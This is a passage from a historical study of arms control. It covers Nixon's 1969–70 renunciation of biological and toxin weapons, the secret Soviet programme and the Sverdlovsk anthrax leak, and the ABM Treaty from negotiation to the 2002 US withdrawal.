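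The Pentagon was late with its contribution, and Kissinger extended the deadline to 5 October, according to the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, an index of government papers. The delay was awkward for American diplomats because Britain had presented a draft treaty banning biological weapons to the disarmament conference in Geneva in August. Charles Yost, the American ambassador to the United Nations, warned Kissinger that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty without a settled policy.

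In a study, the President's Science Advisory Committee had already recommended that the United States renounce biological attack, stop buying material for it and destroy its stocks. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, sent these findings to Kissinger on 22 October. He also advised publicising any decision to end the programme widely, because years of inconsistent policy had left a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity". Matthew Meselson, a biologist and former Harvard colleague of Kissinger's, had supplied papers arguing that the weapons were very risky and of limited use.

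In a summary for a meeting on 30 October, the NSC staff explained why the weapons seemed unpromising. People who breathe in an agent usually fall ill days or weeks later, so it cannot stop an advancing army. Its effects are hard to predict, and planners could not be confident of confining them even to a large target. Retaliation would be slower still, because the victim would have to recognise an outbreak as an attack, work out who was responsible, deliver its own agent and wait for that to take effect. In an all-out war, nuclear weapons would probably have made biological retaliation redundant. The staff concluded that lethal agents had "no clearly defined military utility". Incapacitants might help against a country with no protection and no means of retaliating, but only if the United States used them first.

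The summary offered four options: keep a full arsenal, keep only incapacitants, do research for both attack and defence, or do it for defence alone. Laird's office recommended the last option. Every other agency agreed except the Joint Chiefs, whose dissent someone added to the page by hand.

### The meeting of 18 November

The NSC met on 18 November. Nixon called biological and chemical warfare a difficult and unpleasant subject about which they had "little real knowledge". The CIA director, Richard Helms, had prepared a briefing in which he acknowledged how little his agency knew about Soviet capabilities and intentions, and Nixon said he hoped they knew more about their own weapons.

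Wheeler argued for keeping the stocks and the ability to make more. He said their main value was deterrence, they cost little, and nobody could verify what an enemy had. Pine Bluff could start production within 30 days, but reopening it after a closure would take two or three years. He thought it would be a catastrophe if the United States could not respond to a biological attack. But he also said such an attack would require a massive conventional or nuclear response, which left little use for the biological stocks.

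DuBridge pointed out that an agent might take two weeks to make anyone ill and that retaliation might take another two. Nobody knew how far it would spread or whether it would start an epidemic. Wheeler then largely gave way. He said the Joint Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and would like at least a small research programme for defence. Laird later said that biological weapons had no deterrent value and that the United States should renounce them while continuing research on immunization. William Rogers, the secretary of state, remarked that there was not much disagreement.

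Much of the remaining discussion was about presentation. Nixon suggested moving some research to the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, where the government would still get the information it needed and the scientists would be more comfortable with the work. He wanted a positive public statement that showed leadership without neglecting national security.

The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), or NSDM 35, set out Nixon's decisions a week later. The United States would renounce lethal and incapacitating biological weapons, and Laird would recommend how to dispose of the stocks. Research would continue for defence only, but it could cover the offensive aspects scientists needed to understand to design defences. This exception was hard to avoid, because a scientist cannot test a vaccine or a detector without knowing what an attacker might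 use, but it meant that some permitted experiments would look much like forbidden ones.

Nixon announced the decision in the Roosevelt Room of the White House, according to the text of his *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) in the presidential papers. Wampler places the speech at Fort Detrick, perhaps confusing it with Nixon's 1971 visit there. Nixon said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and could cause global epidemics. He also endorsed the principles of the British draft treaty.

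### Closing the toxin loophole

Neither the speech nor NSDM 35 mentioned toxins, the poisons that living things produce. A toxin cannot reproduce or pass from one person to another, so it resembles a chemical weapon in use. But the army made its main toxins by growing bacteria, as it did for biological weapons. Members of Congress noticed the omission, and the *New York Times* reported a dispute inside the government over whether toxins were chemical or biological weapons.

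The stocks included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin, one of the deadliest poisons known, a few hundred pounds of an incapacitating toxin from the bacterium *Staphylococcus*, and small research quantities of shellfish poison and snake venom. The Joint Chiefs thought only the incapacitating toxin was worth further research and development. If the government had classed toxins as chemical weapons, the army could have kept plants for growing dangerous bacteria in bulk, and outsiders would have had little reason to believe that the government had given up biological weapons.

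Kissinger ordered a second review, NSSM 85. According to Mauroni, a navy captain from the State Department had to explain to Kissinger what a toxin was and how it differed from a nerve agent. In February 1970 Nixon renounced toxin weapons as well, whether bacteria made the toxin or chemists synthesized it. Under the resulting policy, the United States gave up much less in chemical warfare than in biological warfare.

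| Weapon or activity | What the United States did in 1969–1970 |
|---|---|
| Lethal and incapacitating biological weapons | Gave them up |
| Toxin weapons | Gave them up |
| Research on biological defence | Continued it, including any study of offensive methods that defence required |
| Lethal chemical weapons | Kept them for retaliation and promised again not to use them first |
| Incapacitating chemical weapons | Continued research and extended the same promise to them |
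| Tear gas and herbicides | Kept the right to use them in war |

### Why Nixon did it

Wampler points out that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs, so historians have had to infer their reasons from the papers. The best documented reason is that the weapons had little military value. Almost every agency accepted this, and Wheeler barely resisted once DuBridge had described the delays. However, Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, which discusses Ed Regis's history of the programme, notes that Nixon ended it just when it had "finally reached fruition". The weapons could probably have made very large numbers of people ill, but they had little value for a country that could already destroy its enemies within an hour.

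Biological weapons might appeal more to a poorer country. The NSC staff thought that virtually any industrial nation could make the agents, and they were fairly cheap, which is why people have called them the "poor man's atomic bomb." The United States therefore had a lot to lose if they spread, and its own research was showing others how to make them. *Biological warfare* treats this concern as a real motive for giving them up and considers the official message that they had little use misleading. The motive is plausible, but it hardly appears in the minutes of the November meeting, so it may describe the thinking of scientists such as Meselson better than Nixon's.

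Laird's wish to protect the chemical arsenal is much clearer in those minutes. He complained that people who opposed biological warfare went on to oppose chemical warfare, which he considered necessary for deterrence. He had told his staff months earlier to stop using the joint abbreviation "CBW", and the first item in NSDM 35 ended its use throughout the government. For Laird, giving up biological weapons, which nobody could defend in public, made it easier to keep chemical weapons.

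Nixon also wanted credit as a peacemaker. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson, his predecessor, "couldn't have gotten" such results because he lacked the confidence of the public and world leaders. The evidence that Nixon wanted to avoid a fight during arms talks is less direct. Strategic arms talks with the Soviet Union had opened in Helsinki the day before the NSC met, and diplomats at the UN and in Geneva were pressing for a position on biological weapons.

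The weapons' low military value probably explains why the armed services gave in so easily, but not why the decision came in 1969, since the weapons had been slow and unpredictable for 25 years. The protests, the British draft and Laird's concern for chemical weapons better explain the timing.

### The treaty and the secret Soviet programme

The British draft became the basis of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents and toxins, except in types and amounts justified for peaceful or protective work. It does not provide for inspections. A state that suspects a violation may complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, could veto any action.

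The Soviet Union signed the treaty and violated it on a very large scale. Soviet scientists had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises a 2012 book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed about a dozen former participants. They found that as the Soviet government signed, it was starting a massive expansion that produced by far the largest and most sophisticated programme any country has run. The highest estimates put its peak workforce at about 60,000, spread over dozens of institutes, factories and test sites.

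The Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction at the US National Defense University traces the orders to the Politburo, the Central Committee and the military's General Staff. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also did legitimate medical research. A programme code-named Ferment developed weapons against people, and another, Ekology, developed them against animals and plants.

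Soviet scientists used genetic engineering, whereas earlier programmes elsewhere had relied on traditional microbiology. Some tried to combine genes from different viruses in one organism. Others tried to remove the surface features that laboratories use to recognise a germ, so that doctors would take longer to identify the disease. A project called Hunter tried to combine a bacterium with a virus, so that an antibiotic given to kill the bacterium would release the virus.

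The military value of the Soviet program is less clear. Soviet plans for all-out war called for waves of plague to kill survivors of the nuclear attack, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). But Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that the Soviet Union never completed or tested a system for delivering germs on the SS-18, its largest intercontinental missile. They could not establish the weapons' intended targets or the circumstances in which Soviet leaders would have used them.

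### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

In early April 1979, people began dying of anthrax in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), an industrial city in the Urals. At least 66 died. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten meat from infected animals. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city and asked Moscow for an explanation in 1980. Moscow again blamed infected meat, and the treaty gave the Americans no right to inspect the site. Meselson himself found the Soviet account plausible for years.

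The truth came out only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples and notes from the autopsies, which showed chest damage typical of inhaled anthrax. In 1992 Meselson took a team to the city to interview survivors and the families of the dead, and they mapped where the victims had been during the day on Monday 2 April. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres south from the laboratory to the edge of the city. Farm animals had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction that day. Contaminated meat would not have produced this pattern. The team estimated that the laboratory might have released less than a gram of spores.

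A senior scientist from the wider programme defected to Britain in 1989 and described its work. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) reports on internal documents in which Soviet leaders debated how to keep up the deception while Britain and the United States protested. In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had kept its offensive programme throughout the Cold War, as New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* recounts. Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, also acknowledged that military work had caused the deaths there. By 2012, when Leitenberg and Zilinskas published their book, Russia's official position was that no offensive programme had ever existed.

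### The Soviet belief in an American hoax

Many people in the Soviet programme believed that the United States was breaking its word too. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, writes in his memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's renunciation was a hoax.

American intelligence had encouraged that belief in the late 1960s by feeding the Soviet Union false information implying that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme. One channel was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer working for the Americans. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) describes the deception and asks whether its planners had been too clever. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call it "a horrendous mistake", though they say only that it may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held.

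The CIA gave further reason for suspicion by disobeying Nixon's order. In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church revealed that the agency had kept a secret store of poisons, part of an older project that included plans to assassinate foreign leaders. The hearings dealt mainly with about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and a few milligrams of cobra venom. Wampler gives a longer list, including 100 grams of anthrax and some smallpox virus. These amounts were far too small for a military arsenal, but keeping them violated the policy and showed that a president could not be sure his own government had complied with it.

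Wampler thinks such revelations probably helped motivate the Soviet programme. The Church hearings probably did little to start it, because the expansion was already under way by 1972. The earlier deception fits the timing better. Soviet leaders may also have assumed that no government would abandon a weapon so soon after perfecting it, or may simply have seen an opportunity in the new genetics. The archives that might settle the question are closed.

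American openness also seems to have helped Soviet designers. In the 1970s, the United States declassified many papers from its old programme. The Soviet Union later produced a small bomb for scattering biological agents, the Gshch-304, that closely resembled an American design described in those papers. The United States tried to reclassify many of them in 2001, long after distributing them.

### Whether the cheating mattered

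The Soviet programme is the main objection to Nixon's policy. The United States destroyed its weapons and trusted a treaty without inspections, and the Soviet Union used the treaty as cover for building more. A critic can reasonably argue from this that a state should never give up a weapon until it can check that its rival has done the same.

Defenders of the decision reply that it never depended on Soviet compliance, because the United States was about as safe without biological weapons as with them. It deterred biological attack mainly with nuclear weapons, which could reach their targets in half an hour and which the Soviet Union could not stop. Biological retaliation would have taken perhaps a month, and the threat of it would hardly have deterred Soviet leaders who were not afraid of nuclear retaliation.

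In the trust dilemma described earlier, a mutual race was worth 2 to each side and holding back alone was worth 1. If the rival's weapon gives it no useful advantage, holding back alone is also worth 2. Let *p* again be the probability that the rival holds back. Racing is still worth 2 + *p*, but holding back is now worth 2 + 2*p*. Holding back is therefore better if there is any chance that the rival will too, and equally good if there is none. Because keeping the weapon is also expensive and politically damaging, giving it up is better even if the rival is certain to race.

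This reply is strong when judged by what the United States lost. The country gave up a modest programme that its own military chief did not defend for long. Kissinger's aides had noted that production could resume quickly, according to the U.S. State Department's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. That became harder as the government turned Pine Bluff and much of Fort Detrick over to civilian research. Mauroni argues that chemical and biological weapons gave leaders a step between conventional and nuclear war. His argument is more persuasive for chemical weapons, which act quickly and were kept by the United States.

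Nuclear deterrence works only if the victim knows whom to punish. The NSC staff recognised in 1969 that a secret biological attack could kill a large part of the population and that the government might never identify the attacker. Biological weapons would not have solved this problem, because retaliating with them also requires knowing who attacked. The remedies were vaccines, medical care and better warning devices. Soviet cheating did matter for these defences, because the United States needed to know which diseases to prepare for. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe American intelligence on the Soviet programme in the 1970s as meagre and often of dubious value.

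Soviet cheating harmed other people more than it harmed the United States. The dead at Sverdlovsk were Soviet citizens. Alibek warned that the knowledge his laboratories had produced spread to hostile governments and terrorist groups after 1991, and the strains may still exist in Russian military freezers. Countries without nuclear weapons also depended more on Soviet honesty than the United States did, because they had no comparable deterrent. The argument that cheating did not matter therefore applies mainly to American security.

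However, keeping the American arsenal probably would not have prevented any of these harms. The Soviet programme began decades before Nixon's decision, and an openly armed United States would have given its managers a stronger argument for expanding it. A verified treaty might have prevented the harms, but none was available.

Still, biological weapons did not spread as widely as many observers had feared. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives the convention a major part of the credit. The military drawbacks that put off the Joint Chiefs probably also contributed, and it is hard to separate the two effects.

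The argument could apply to other technologies, including frontier AI, only where a state has another way to offset what its rival gains by cheating.

### Compliance and inspection since the Cold War

The United States still accuses Russia of violating the BWC. In 2021 the State Department concluded that Russia "maintains an offensive BW program", a finding that the U.S. Congress quoted in a bill. The U.S. State Department (2025) compliance report has separate findings on China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. According to The Washington Times (2025), the report says that in 2024 China's military continued biological and toxin research with possible military uses and used AI in the work. It also raises concerns about research in the other three countries.

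These are judgements by one government about its rivals, and outsiders cannot easily check them. Leitenberg and Zilinskas were more cautious about Russia in 2012. They thought it might have kept parts of an offensive programme, but nobody outside knew what had happened in three military laboratories since 1992. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* repeats Russian accusations that Germany ran a military biological programme in Ukraine, and says that without verification the treaty is becoming an arena for such charges.

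States spent much of the 1990s negotiating a protocol that would have added monitoring to the convention. The talks collapsed in 2001 after George W. Bush's administration rejected the draft, doubting that inspectors could detect cheating and fearing that they would expose American defensive research and companies' trade secrets. The first objection is serious because biology is *dual use*, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and its operators can clean it before inspectors arrive. The fear of exposure reflects the same transparency–security trade-off that kept inspectors away from satellites in the 1960s.

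The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States later in 2001 showed that defensive research has dangers of its own. The FBI eventually blamed a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, who died before any trial.

A working group that the treaty's members created in 2022 is trying again. It covers verification and six other subjects, including scientific advice and help for countries under attack. It decides by consensus, so any member can block a result. CBW Events reported that delegations had agreed on 90.6 per cent of the draft report's text by 18 August 2026, but that agreement is provisional until they accept the whole document. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. The chair had also set aside several disputes, including one over when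 new bodies would need consensus to act.

The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a message that AI and biotechnology were making biological weapons easier to develop and that the convention still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The convention's members are due to consider the group's report at a review conference in 2027.

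## Agreeing not to build a defence: the ABM Treaty, 1972–2002

On 26 May 1972 Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which each side promised not to defend its national territory against long-range ballistic missiles. The two sides negotiated a limit because both had already started work. The Soviet Union was building a defence around Moscow, and the United States was preparing sites beside its own missile fields. Missile defence had the support of the president, the secretary of defence and half the Senate, whereas hardly anyone in Washington would defend biological weapons by 1969. The treaty is therefore a harder test of whether rivals can give up something that powerful people want. It lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

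### Why a shield can be dangerous

An ABM system tracks incoming warheads by radar and fires interceptors to destroy them. The American interceptors of the 1960s carried nuclear warheads because engineers could not yet guide an interceptor to a direct hit. Protecting people from nuclear attack can be harmful, depending on which side strikes first.

Suppose, for illustration, that two rivals have 1,000 warheads each, and one also has 100 interceptors that each work 80 per cent of the time. If the side without interceptors launches all its warheads, the interceptors stop at most about 80 and the other 920 arrive. But if the side with interceptors attacks first and destroys all but 50 of the other side's warheads, it can fire two interceptors at each of the 50. The probability that both miss is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, so about two warheads get through.

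| Situation | Warheads the rival can launch | Arrive with no defence | Arrive despite 100 interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks first | 1,000 | 1,000 | About 920 |
| The rival retaliates after a first strike | 50 | 50 | About 2 |

The defence barely helps a country that waits for a full attack, but it stops almost all of the retaliation if that country strikes first. The rival can work this out too, so in a crisis it has reason to expect a surprise attack and to fire its missiles before it loses them.

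The defence also gives the rival a reason to build more in peacetime. To land 50 warheads in retaliation, the rival would need 130 to survive a first strike, because the interceptors would stop 80. If only one in 20 survives, as before, it needs 2,600 warheads in all instead of 1,000. Henry Kissinger made this argument to Congress in June 1972, saying that limiting defences "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems" (quoted in Burr, 2001, *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, a collection of declassified documents).

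Kissinger had earlier seen the same effect as an advantage. In May 1969 he told Nixon that a ban on ABM systems was "probably not in our interest", because it would improve the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate after an American first strike. He doubted that a president who expected heavier retaliation would be as resolute in a crisis. The White House had therefore considered the possibility that worried some Soviet planners, that an American shield might support an American attack.

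The illustration overstates how well the defence would work. Submarines at sea would survive a first strike, decoys would draw off interceptors, and one faulty radar could make many interceptors fail together. If each interceptor worked only 40 per cent of the time, 18 of the 50 warheads would arrive, which should deter any leader from attacking. But the rival cannot be sure that the defence is that poor. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, argue that rivals respond to what a defence might become as well as to what it can do now. A defence can therefore provoke a build-up even if it would protect no one.

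Some defences are less troubling. Interceptors around missile silos help more missiles survive, which makes a first strike against them less attractive. A small system might stop an accidental launch or a few missiles from a minor power. But the rival may see either one as the start of a national defence.

### From Glassboro to a tied Senate

Lyndon Johnson wanted to avoid a race in missile defences, which would have been expensive and unpopular during the Vietnam War. According to John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control*, he also feared that conservatives would punish him for holding back alone, so he and Robert McNamara sought an agreement with Moscow. In June 1967 they met the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin in Glassboro, New Jersey. McNamara told him that the United States would answer a Soviet defence with more offensive missiles. Kosygin replied indignantly that defence was moral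 and attack immoral.

Three months later McNamara announced Sentinel, a thin defence against the missiles that officials expected China to build. In the same speech he argued against a heavier system designed to stop Soviet missiles. The army chose sites near large cities, where many residents did not want nuclear-armed interceptors nearby. Moscow agreed to talks in 1968, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed them until Johnson had left office.

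Nixon had promised conservative voters that he would restore American strategic superiority. His secretary of defence, Melvin Laird, and Laird's deputy, David Packard, believed the United States' strengths in precision manufacturing, electronics and computing would eventually let it build a far better defence than the Soviet Union could. In March 1969 the administration replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, a plan for 12 sites across the country. The first two would protect Minuteman missiles, the main American ICBMs, near Grand Forks in North Dakota and Malmstrom in Montana.

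Opponents in Congress thought Safeguard would not work, would speed up the arms race or would mostly serve the defence industry. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over money for the first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in the system's favour.

### Why the Pentagon backed a low limit

By that autumn Laird and Packard had concluded that Congress would not pay for all 12 sites any time soon. Maurer shows that they still believed in missile defence but began to promote a strict limit. If Congress would allow the United States only two sites, a treaty could hold the Soviet Union to about the same number.

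Their new position suited William Rogers, the secretary of state, and Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the American delegation. Both wanted a ban or a very low limit because they thought ABM systems would upset the strategic balance.

In April 1970 the US delegation proposed, among other options, limiting each side to one ABM site, around its capital. Burr suggests that Nixon and Kissinger may have expected Moscow to refuse, which would have strengthened their case to Congress for more Safeguard sites. Instead the Soviet delegation showed interest almost at once. Laird worried that Congress would hear about it and become even less willing to pay for Safeguard. Sixteen months later Kissinger, still puzzled by his own offer, told a member of the US delegation, "I can't understand how it happened".

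During the Senate debate in the summer of 1970, it seemed that Congress might fund more than two sites if they protected missiles instead of cities, and Laird and Packard came to regret the April proposals. On 26 March 1971 the American delegation asked for four American sites against one Soviet site. The Soviet delegates thought this absurd and wondered why the Americans would not keep to a solution the two sides had largely agreed on. The Americans later reduced their request to three sites, then two. The Pentagon next proposed putting thousands of short-range interceptors beside individual missile silos, with the Soviet Union still limited to its one site at Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger rejected this because they thought Moscow would accept only equality.

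The extra sites would have had little military value. In January 1971, National Security Council staff estimated that, against the worst threat they foresaw for 1979, four Safeguard sites would save only about ten more of the planned 1,000 Minuteman missiles than no defence would. That August, Kissinger admitted privately that he had no "military rationale" for the missile sites. He wanted to keep asking for them because the administration had already asked Congress for the money, and because he thought they put pressure on Moscow.

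Kissinger was also negotiating in secret with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Their talks led the two governments to announce on 20 May 1971 that they would work out an ABM agreement alongside a freeze on some offensive missiles. The delegations did most of the detailed work. In April 1972, on a flight back from a skiing trip in Lapland, Raymond Garthoff, by then the American delegation's executive secretary, discussed a formula with two Soviet colleagues that would allow each side two sites, one to defend its capital and one to defend a missile field. About a week later Brezhnev read the formula to Kissinger in Moscow, describing it as a response to an American proposal. Kissinger had planned to hold out for a slight American advantage, but he accepted the formula.

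The treaty set equal limits, which made it less obvious how much Laird and Packard had kept. The United States could operate a base, learn from it and go on testing. Smith's allies had argued for a complete ban, which would have been easier to verify because any test would have broken it. Laird and Packard accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating so that American testing could continue. Officials in the Pentagon and on the National Security Council staff also insisted on a right to withdraw, which the Soviet delegates considered unnecessary. In Maurer's account, these officials saw the treaty as a way to hold back Soviet defences until the United States had the technology and political support for a full system.

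A more familiar explanation is that both governments had accepted mutual vulnerability and wrote it into a treaty. That describes the views of Rogers and Smith well, but not those of Laird and Packard. The role of Congress helps to reconcile the two explanations. Many of the senators who nearly stopped Safeguard shared Smith's fear of an arms race, and without their opposition the Pentagon would probably have had no interest in a low limit. The case for mutual vulnerability never convinced the Pentagon's leaders, but it helped to produce the treaty by making money for missile defence scarce.

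### What Moscow wanted

Historians know much less about the Soviet side, and their evidence comes largely from American notes of conversations. These suggest that Soviet officials changed their minds after Glassboro. When the strategic arms talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said he was concerned that ABM systems were destabilizing. Kissinger thought Moscow probably still wanted a limited defence against third countries, which would have included China.

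The Moscow system's technical limits may explain part of the change. In August 1970 the CIA reported that the Soviet Union had greatly reduced its plans for the system. CIA analysts thought Soviet leaders had probably recognised that an attacker could send more warheads than it could handle at once, or make it use up its interceptors. Safeguard also worried the Soviet delegates, and the Soviet Union had good reason to limit defences if it expected to lose a race to build them.

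In late 1971 the Soviet delegation proposed that the treaty explicitly rule out defence of a country's whole territory. Smith told Kissinger this was "evidence" that Moscow accepted the "theory of mutual deterrence". His own delegation had been more cautious a few days earlier, noting that the broad wording might be a way to head off the specific limits the Americans wanted on radars and future weapons. Aleksander Shchukin, a Soviet delegate, asked why the treaty should prohibit new components that could do the same job better and more cheaply.

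The record fits a government that had accepted mutual vulnerability in principle equally as well as one that could not build a good defence and feared that its rival might. Moscow's decision to keep its one site suggests that it had not given up on defence altogether.

### What the treaty allowed and banned

The main rules, summarised from the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* and from Burr's documents, were as follows.

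| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Defence of the whole country | Forbidden, as was preparing a base for one |
| Fixed sites on land | Two for each side in 1972 and one after a 1974 protocol, with up to 100 interceptors at each |
| What a site could protect | The capital or a field of ICBMs |
| ABM radars | Only within 150 kilometres of the permitted site |
| New early-warning radars | Only on the edge of the country, facing outward |
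| Sea-, air-, space- and mobile land-based systems | No development, testing or deployment |
| Research, and tests of fixed land-based systems | Allowed |
| Withdrawal | Allowed on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened a country's "supreme interests" |

Neither country wanted both of the sites the treaty allowed. Congress would not pay for a site at Washington, and the Soviet Union had no interest in defending a missile field. In July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev agreed to limit each country to one site. The Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow. The United States put 100 interceptors beside its missiles near Grand Forks and activated them in October 1975. It shut them down within months because they gave too little protection for their cost, and so had no defence against long-range missiles for most of the treaty's life.

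The limits on radars were meant to prevent *breakout*, in which a state moves from compliance to a forbidden capability before its rival can respond. A state might build and store interceptors in secret, but they are of little use without large radars to track incoming warheads. Such radars take years to build, and satellites can photograph the construction from the start. The limits therefore gave each side time to respond if the other began preparing a national defence.

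Each side relied on national technical means, such as satellites and radars, to check the other. The treaty was the first to forbid interference with them, and it created the joint Standing Consultative Commission to discuss suspected violations. The negotiators also based some rules on what satellites and radars could detect. Because neither side could see into the other's laboratories, they understood the ban on developing mobile and space-based systems to apply only once field testing began.

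Technologies that did not yet exist were harder to cover. In 1971 American officials disagreed about whether the treaty should restrict devices such as lasers, which one diplomat admitted sounded like "Buck Rogers", the science-fiction hero. The Joint Chiefs opposed any restriction, while Smith wanted to cover every conceivable system. Packard unexpectedly sided with Smith. Nixon then told the delegation to seek a ban on developing, testing, producing or deploying any defence based in space, in the air, at sea or on mobile launchers. He allowed research on lasers at fixed sites on land to continue, but told the delegation not to discuss it in detail, to avoid revealing American interest.

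Shchukin objected that no serious treaty had ever prohibited "something unknown". In early 1972, the delegations finally agreed on a supplementary statement that if either side created ABM systems "based on other physical principles", the two governments would discuss specific limits on them. According to the American account of the talks, neither side could deploy such a system in the meantime.

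### A radar in Siberia and a shield in space

In 1983 American satellites detected a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast across Soviet territory, which the treaty prohibited for an early-warning radar. Soviet officials said it would track spacecraft, a purpose the treaty allowed. The Reagan administration called the radar a violation.

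In 1987 the Soviet government let a group from the US Congress visit the site. The visitors found an unfinished and poorly built radar that seemed ill suited to guiding interceptors. Two years later the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it. The Soviets had probably chosen the site to save money, because covering the same approach lawfully would have meant building in the remote and frozen northeast. The treaty's monitoring worked as intended, since the Americans found the radar before it was ready for use, but it took six more years and a change of leadership for the Soviet government to admit the violation.

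Ronald Reagan's own plans strained the treaty further. In March 1983 he proposed research into a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. Under the resulting Strategic Defense Initiative, or SDI, researchers studied lasers and other weapons, many of them for use in space. The treaty allowed research but banned developing and testing space-based systems, and Reagan complained that this ban could "set us back".

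Under the traditional reading, the treaty's ban on space-based systems covered every technology. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a broader interpretation of what the treaty allowed, in which the ban applied only to the kinds of equipment that existed in 1972. Under this reading, anything based on other physical principles fell under the supplementary statement, so the United States could develop and test it, even in space, and needed to consult Moscow only before deploying it.

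The documents that Burr collected favour the traditional reading, although Maurer describes the negotiating record as ambiguous. In August 1971 Nixon instructed his negotiators to seek a ban on testing any space-based system, current or future. In January 1972 a Soviet negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, told the Americans that his side accepted their position on future systems "entirely", provided that it was written as an agreed interpretation instead of an article. Participants in the original talks also criticised the broad reading, and Congress refused to pay for tests that depended on it. The Clinton administration later restored the traditional reading.

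SDI also affected talks on offensive weapons. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing on very deep cuts. Gorbachev made them conditional on keeping SDI in the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused. The ABM Treaty's supporters would have predicted this, since a country that fears a future shield has reason to keep its missiles. But Moscow later dropped the condition and signed a treaty on large cuts in 1991, when it was clearer that SDI would produce nothing soon.

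### The American withdrawal

By the late 1990s many American conservatives believed missile defence was ready for serious testing. They were less worried about Russia than about North Korea and other countries that might soon have a few long-range missiles. Bill Clinton tried to change the treaty to allow a limited national defence, but Russia would not agree.

Condoleezza Rice, George W. Bush's national security adviser, said openly that the treaty was too restrictive for the tests the administration wanted, and the administration did not try to reinterpret it as Reagan's had. The Pentagon planned to use radars from other programmes in ABM tests, which the treaty forbade, and to put interceptor silos in Alaska.

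In November 2001 Washington and Moscow were reportedly close to a deal that would permit more tests, cut offensive forces and leave the treaty in place for the time being. On 13 December Bush announced that the United States would withdraw. He said the treaty prevented it from developing defences against terrorists and "rogue states", and that the two countries no longer needed to base their relationship on the ability to destroy each other. The Arms Control Association notes that he had promised during his campaign to offer Russia amendments first, but his administration never proposed any. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, under the withdrawal clause that Pentagon officials had insisted on 30 years before.

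### Two verdicts

Supporters of mutual vulnerability saw the withdrawal as a betrayal because it allowed a weapon they considered dangerous in any circumstances. Maurer points out that Laird and Packard would have seen it as the treaty working as planned. The treaty had held back Soviet and Russian defences while American research continued, and the United States left when its technology and domestic politics seemed favourable.

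Events in the first years after the withdrawal supported Bush's decision. Vladimir Putin called it a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. In May 2002 he and Bush agreed to cut their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each. The American defence was also modest. By 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, fewer than half the number the treaty had allowed at one site, though these are meant to cover the whole country. North Korea tested intercontinental missiles that year, so the threat Bush had described was real.

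The record since the United States withdrew in 2002 is worse. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia abandoned a treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018 Putin announced several new ways to deliver nuclear weapons, including a hypersonic glider that can manoeuvre around defences, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone. He presented them as a direct response to the withdrawal, and Lamb and Grego agree that the withdrawal gave Russia and China a powerful incentive to develop such weapons. China has since expanded its arsenal and flown the near-orbital glider that American officials reported in 2021.

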